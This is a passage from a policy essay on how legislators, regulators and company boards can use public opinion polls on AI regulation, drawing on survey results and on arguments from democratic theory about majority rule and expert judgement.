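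Surveys can also show experts how public acceptance of AI differs between uses, which technical work can't. The EU's AI Act treats AI for health care and AI for hiring as "high-risk", but *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* found that people accepted AI more readily in medical diagnosis than in hiring decisions. A regulator might respond by giving job applicants stronger rights to a human decision. Lower acceptance does not prove greater danger, though, so the finding can't replace a risk assessment. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026) similarly argues for asking people about particular risks in particular uses, because the answers show regulators which concerns their rules must address.

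Sponsors can also get a favourable result by choosing the wording. Weissberg predicted in 2001 that if pollsters started including risks in their questions, each interest group would commission surveys with its own "reasonable" estimate. The rival polls on California's SB 1047 confirmed his prediction. Sponsors can reduce the problem by publishing the full questionnaire, or by drafting it with an opponent, as the AI Policy Institute did with Dean Ball.

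Wording has less effect on the general direction of opinion. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* cites two versions of a question the AI Policy Institute asked about the pace of AI. In both, 72% wanted to slow it down, while the share who wanted to speed it up rose from 8% to 15% when the question gave more detail. Either result would justify a legislative hearing, but legislators would need more than that to decide the terms of a bill.

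American polls also leave out most of the people whom American AI companies affect, and those people might answer very differently. Aaronson and Moreno cite a 2023 survey of 24,000 people in 21 countries, in which respondents preferred that AI companies do the regulating, the option that most American voters distrusted. Axios reports a study by the accounting firm KPMG in which confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI was 49% in the United States and 45% in Britain, but 70% in India and 86% in China.

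American polls leave out foreigners, but so do American elections, so this is no reason to prefer elections. Polls are easier to extend to foreigners, because a pollster can interview people in Lagos. But those people can't vote for Congress, so its members have little to fear from ignoring their answers.

### Should the majority get its way?

Even a well-informed majority may have no right to impose its preference. In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, the blogger Andy Masley contrasts two ideas of democracy. In a "pluralist" democracy, people with very different values share control of the government, and none can force their way of life on the rest. In a "homogenizing" one, the government finds out what the majority believes is good and makes everyone live by it.

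Masley imagines a town that is 80% Catholic and 10% Muslim. If residents vote on everything anyone wants to build, the Muslims probably won't get their mosque. He sees the same impulse in people who claim that nobody is asking for data centres, when about a quarter of Americans say they use chatbots daily. He thinks a product that a quarter of people like should be allowed to exist, even if half hate it and the rest don't care.

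The comparison with mosques works less well for data centres than Masley suggests. A mosque offends some neighbours because of their beliefs, while a data centre may bring noise or higher electricity bills even to people with no opinion about AI. Masley replies that data centres burden their neighbours no more than other industries do, but towns restrict those industries too. His argument is more persuasive when applied to what chatbots say. More Americans view Jefferson Davis, who led the slaveholding Confederacy, positively than negatively, and Masley is glad that the main AI models do not reflect that view.

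He makes an exception for catastrophic risk. He thinks people should have democratic control over whether their neighbours have nuclear weapons, and that they can demand stronger measures against dangerous AI than against ordinary technology. Similarly, it does not seem unjust to him that the Taliban have no say in decisions about a private chatbot, but he would reconsider if AI came to run all of society.

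A majority therefore has a stronger claim to limit dangerous capabilities than to stop other people from using a product it dislikes. But a single rule can do both. A cap on model size might prevent an accident and also delay a treatment that a few patients badly need. The percentage in favour of the cap would not show how much those patients stood to lose.

### How the arguments apply to each use

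The strength of each argument for or against using a poll depends on how officials use it. The table shows this strength for each use.

| Argument | Setting the agenda | Ruling options out | Choosing rules | Justifying a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For: everyone bears the risk | Strong | Strong | Weak | Weak |
| For: elections are rare | Strong | Moderate | Weak | Weak |
| For: few candidates run on AI | Strong | Moderate | Weak | Weak |
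| For: polls offset lobbying | Strong | Strong | Weak | Moderate |
| Against: answers cost nothing | Weak | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Against: rules need technical knowledge | Weak | Moderate | Strong | Moderate |
| Against: sponsors can buy the wording | Weak | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Against: people abroad have no say | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Against: majorities may wrong minorities | Weak | Strong | Strong | Strong |

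Polls are safest for setting the agenda because mistakes there do little harm. Legislators who hold hearings after a misleading poll lose some time, but they can still reject every proposal. Using polls to rule out an option is riskier, since officials may drop a good policy before anyone has explained it. They should do that only when opposition persists after people hear the drawbacks of the alternatives, and when the policy does not protect anyone's basic rights. The one respectable reason to use a poll as justification is to protect a legislator who already agrees with the public but fears the industry's money.

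### Public aims and expert means

In *Toward Representative AI Governance* (2026), Kris Rose, who worked on public consultations at Meta, proposes a compromise in which citizens define values and priorities for AI and experts turn them into workable rules. He says public involvement also builds trust, and cites Taiwan, where trust in government rose from 9% in 2014 to 70% in 2020 as officials introduced new ways to consult citizens. This is weak evidence, because Taiwan also changed its governing party in 2016 and handled the first year of Covid unusually well.

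The philosopher Thomas Christiano develops the idea in much more detail in *Democracy, Public Equality and the Modern State* (2015), where he asks how citizens can be "in the driver's seat" without giving up their jobs to study policy. His answer is that citizens choose society's aims, and legislators, officials and experts faithfully pursue them. He argues that society can recognise experts on engineering or economics but has no agreed standard for identifying experts on what to value.

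Citizens must name their aims and decide how much of one they would give up for another. Christiano (2019), in *Democracy, Participation, and Information*, adds that their choices must be precise enough to guide policy. "Keep AI under human control" is not that precise, however many people agree with it. Christiano also expects citizens to choose through a process that gives them equal power. A poll gives its respondents no power, so an official who follows one carries out only part of Christiano's proposal.

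In *Values-Only Voting?* (2017), the philosopher Jason Brennan attacks the division of labour. He writes that voters often can't tell whether a government has pursued their aims, whereas a yacht owner who knows nothing about sailing can still tell whether the captain has brought him to Bermuda or Haiti. If voters elect a party that promises full employment, and unemployment then doubles, the party may have failed or it may have prevented something worse. Voters would need to understand economics to know which. Brennan also doubts that people can choose sensibly between growth and the environment without knowing how much of one they would have to give up for the other.

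Christiano accepts part of the first objection. He once thought it was enough for the government to pursue citizens' aims, whether or not they knew it was doing so. He now thinks citizens also need reasonable confidence that it is. He argues that they can get this confidence without becoming experts, because rival parties, interest groups and scientists have reasons to expose one another's mistakes. If a party relies on bad science, for example, someone should point it out.

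Alarms are less reliable for frontier AI. Outside scientists can't easily check a model if its developer controls access to it, and a safe record is hard to interpret. Suppose that weak rules leave a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year and strict rules leave a 0.1% chance. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe would be about 90% under the weak rules (0.99¹⁰) and 99% under the strict ones (0.999¹⁰). Voters would therefore learn very little from a safe decade about which kind of rules they had. Reports of smaller incidents would be more informative, a good reason to require them.

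The division doesn't work for the question of how much risk is acceptable, because that question combines an aim with a prediction. For example, experts might offer the public these options (the figures are invented).

| Rules | Chance of a catastrophe in ten years | Delay to new AI products |
|---|---|---|
| Light | 1 in 50 | None |
| Moderate | 1 in 200 | Six months |
| Strict | 1 in 1,000 | Two years |

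Choosing a row is partly choosing an aim, because it depends on how people value safety against earlier benefits. But it also depends heavily on the numbers, which experts have to fill in, and experts disagree enormously about AI. If one group put the risk under light rules at 1 in 5 and another put it at 1 in 100,000, the same citizen could sensibly choose strict rules after hearing the first group and light rules after hearing the second.

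Pollsters could partly fix this by showing people both sets of estimates. If a majority chose moderate rules under either set, legislators could act without settling the experts' dispute. If the choice changed with the estimates, legislators would have to decide which experts to believe, and they could not pass responsibility for that decision to the public.

Christiano also holds that democratic decisions lose their authority when they violate equal political or civil rights or deny people a basic economic minimum. On this view, a majority would have no authority to ban a minority's political speech on the grounds that an AI model helped to write it, but it could still limit dangerous models, even if most AI users opposed the limit.

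### What can anyone infer from 64%?

In an AP-NORC poll, 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast. Someone might use this result to support any of three policies. A licensing rule would require developers to get permission before training or releasing certain models. A compute limit would cap the amount of computation used to train a model. A pause would stop companies from training more capable models for a set time.

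The poll asked about none of these. If three-quarters of the 64% who said "too fast" supported a pause, along with a tenth of everyone else, the pause would have 52% support. If only two-thirds of the first group supported it, it would have 46%. The poll result is therefore compatible with a majority on either side, even before anyone mentions the downsides of a pause. If warnings about downsides reduced support by the same proportions as in the Kosovo poll, even a policy with 64% support would fall to 49% after a vague warning and 29% after a specific one. Nobody knows whether support for an AI policy would fall as steeply.

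A legislator can infer that most Americans would probably welcome an effort to deal with the pace of AI, and that a bill meant to speed it up would start at a disadvantage. But a licence might disappoint some of the 64%. If it tested models only for catastrophic risks, it would do little for Ron Theusch, the truck driver worried about his job. A compute limit acts more directly on the pace of development, but self-driving trucks might arrive just as quickly with smaller models. A pause sounds closest to what people said, but someone can think AI is moving too fast without wanting it to stop. The national figure also doesn't describe opinion in the legislator's own state or district.

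A regulator can do less with a poll than a representative can, because she has only the powers that legislators have given her, and a court may overturn a rule that rests on considerations the law doesn't allow. She could use the poll to decide which problems to investigate first, but not to work out the pass mark for a licence or the size of a compute limit. Even if 90% of the public had said AI was moving too fast, she couldn't order a pause unless the law gave her that power.

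A company's board can act without waiting for a law. It can infer from the poll that supporting a licensing law would probably not anger most Americans, and that boasting about speed might. It could also limit or pause its own training runs, but the poll question was about AI in the whole country. If its rivals carried on, development might hardly slow, and the company would fall behind without giving the 64% what they wanted.

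Each of them would therefore have to ask something more.

| | Licensing rule | Compute limit | Pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislator | Would constituents back this licence if it delayed useful products by a year, and would it change their vote? | Would they accept a limit if China didn't adopt one? | How long a pause would they support, and what should end it? |
| Regulator | Which harms, and how much risk, would people accept from a licensed model? | At what level of compute do dangerous abilities appear, and how much margin for error do people want? | Does the law allow a pause, and what evidence of danger would justify one? |
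| Company board | Would the public trust a licence that the company had helped to design? | Would a limit on this company alone make anyone safer? | Would people still want this company to pause if its rivals refused? |

A pollster could answer most of the legislator's questions with a better survey. The regulator also needs legal advice and tests of the models, and the board needs to know what the company's competitors will do.
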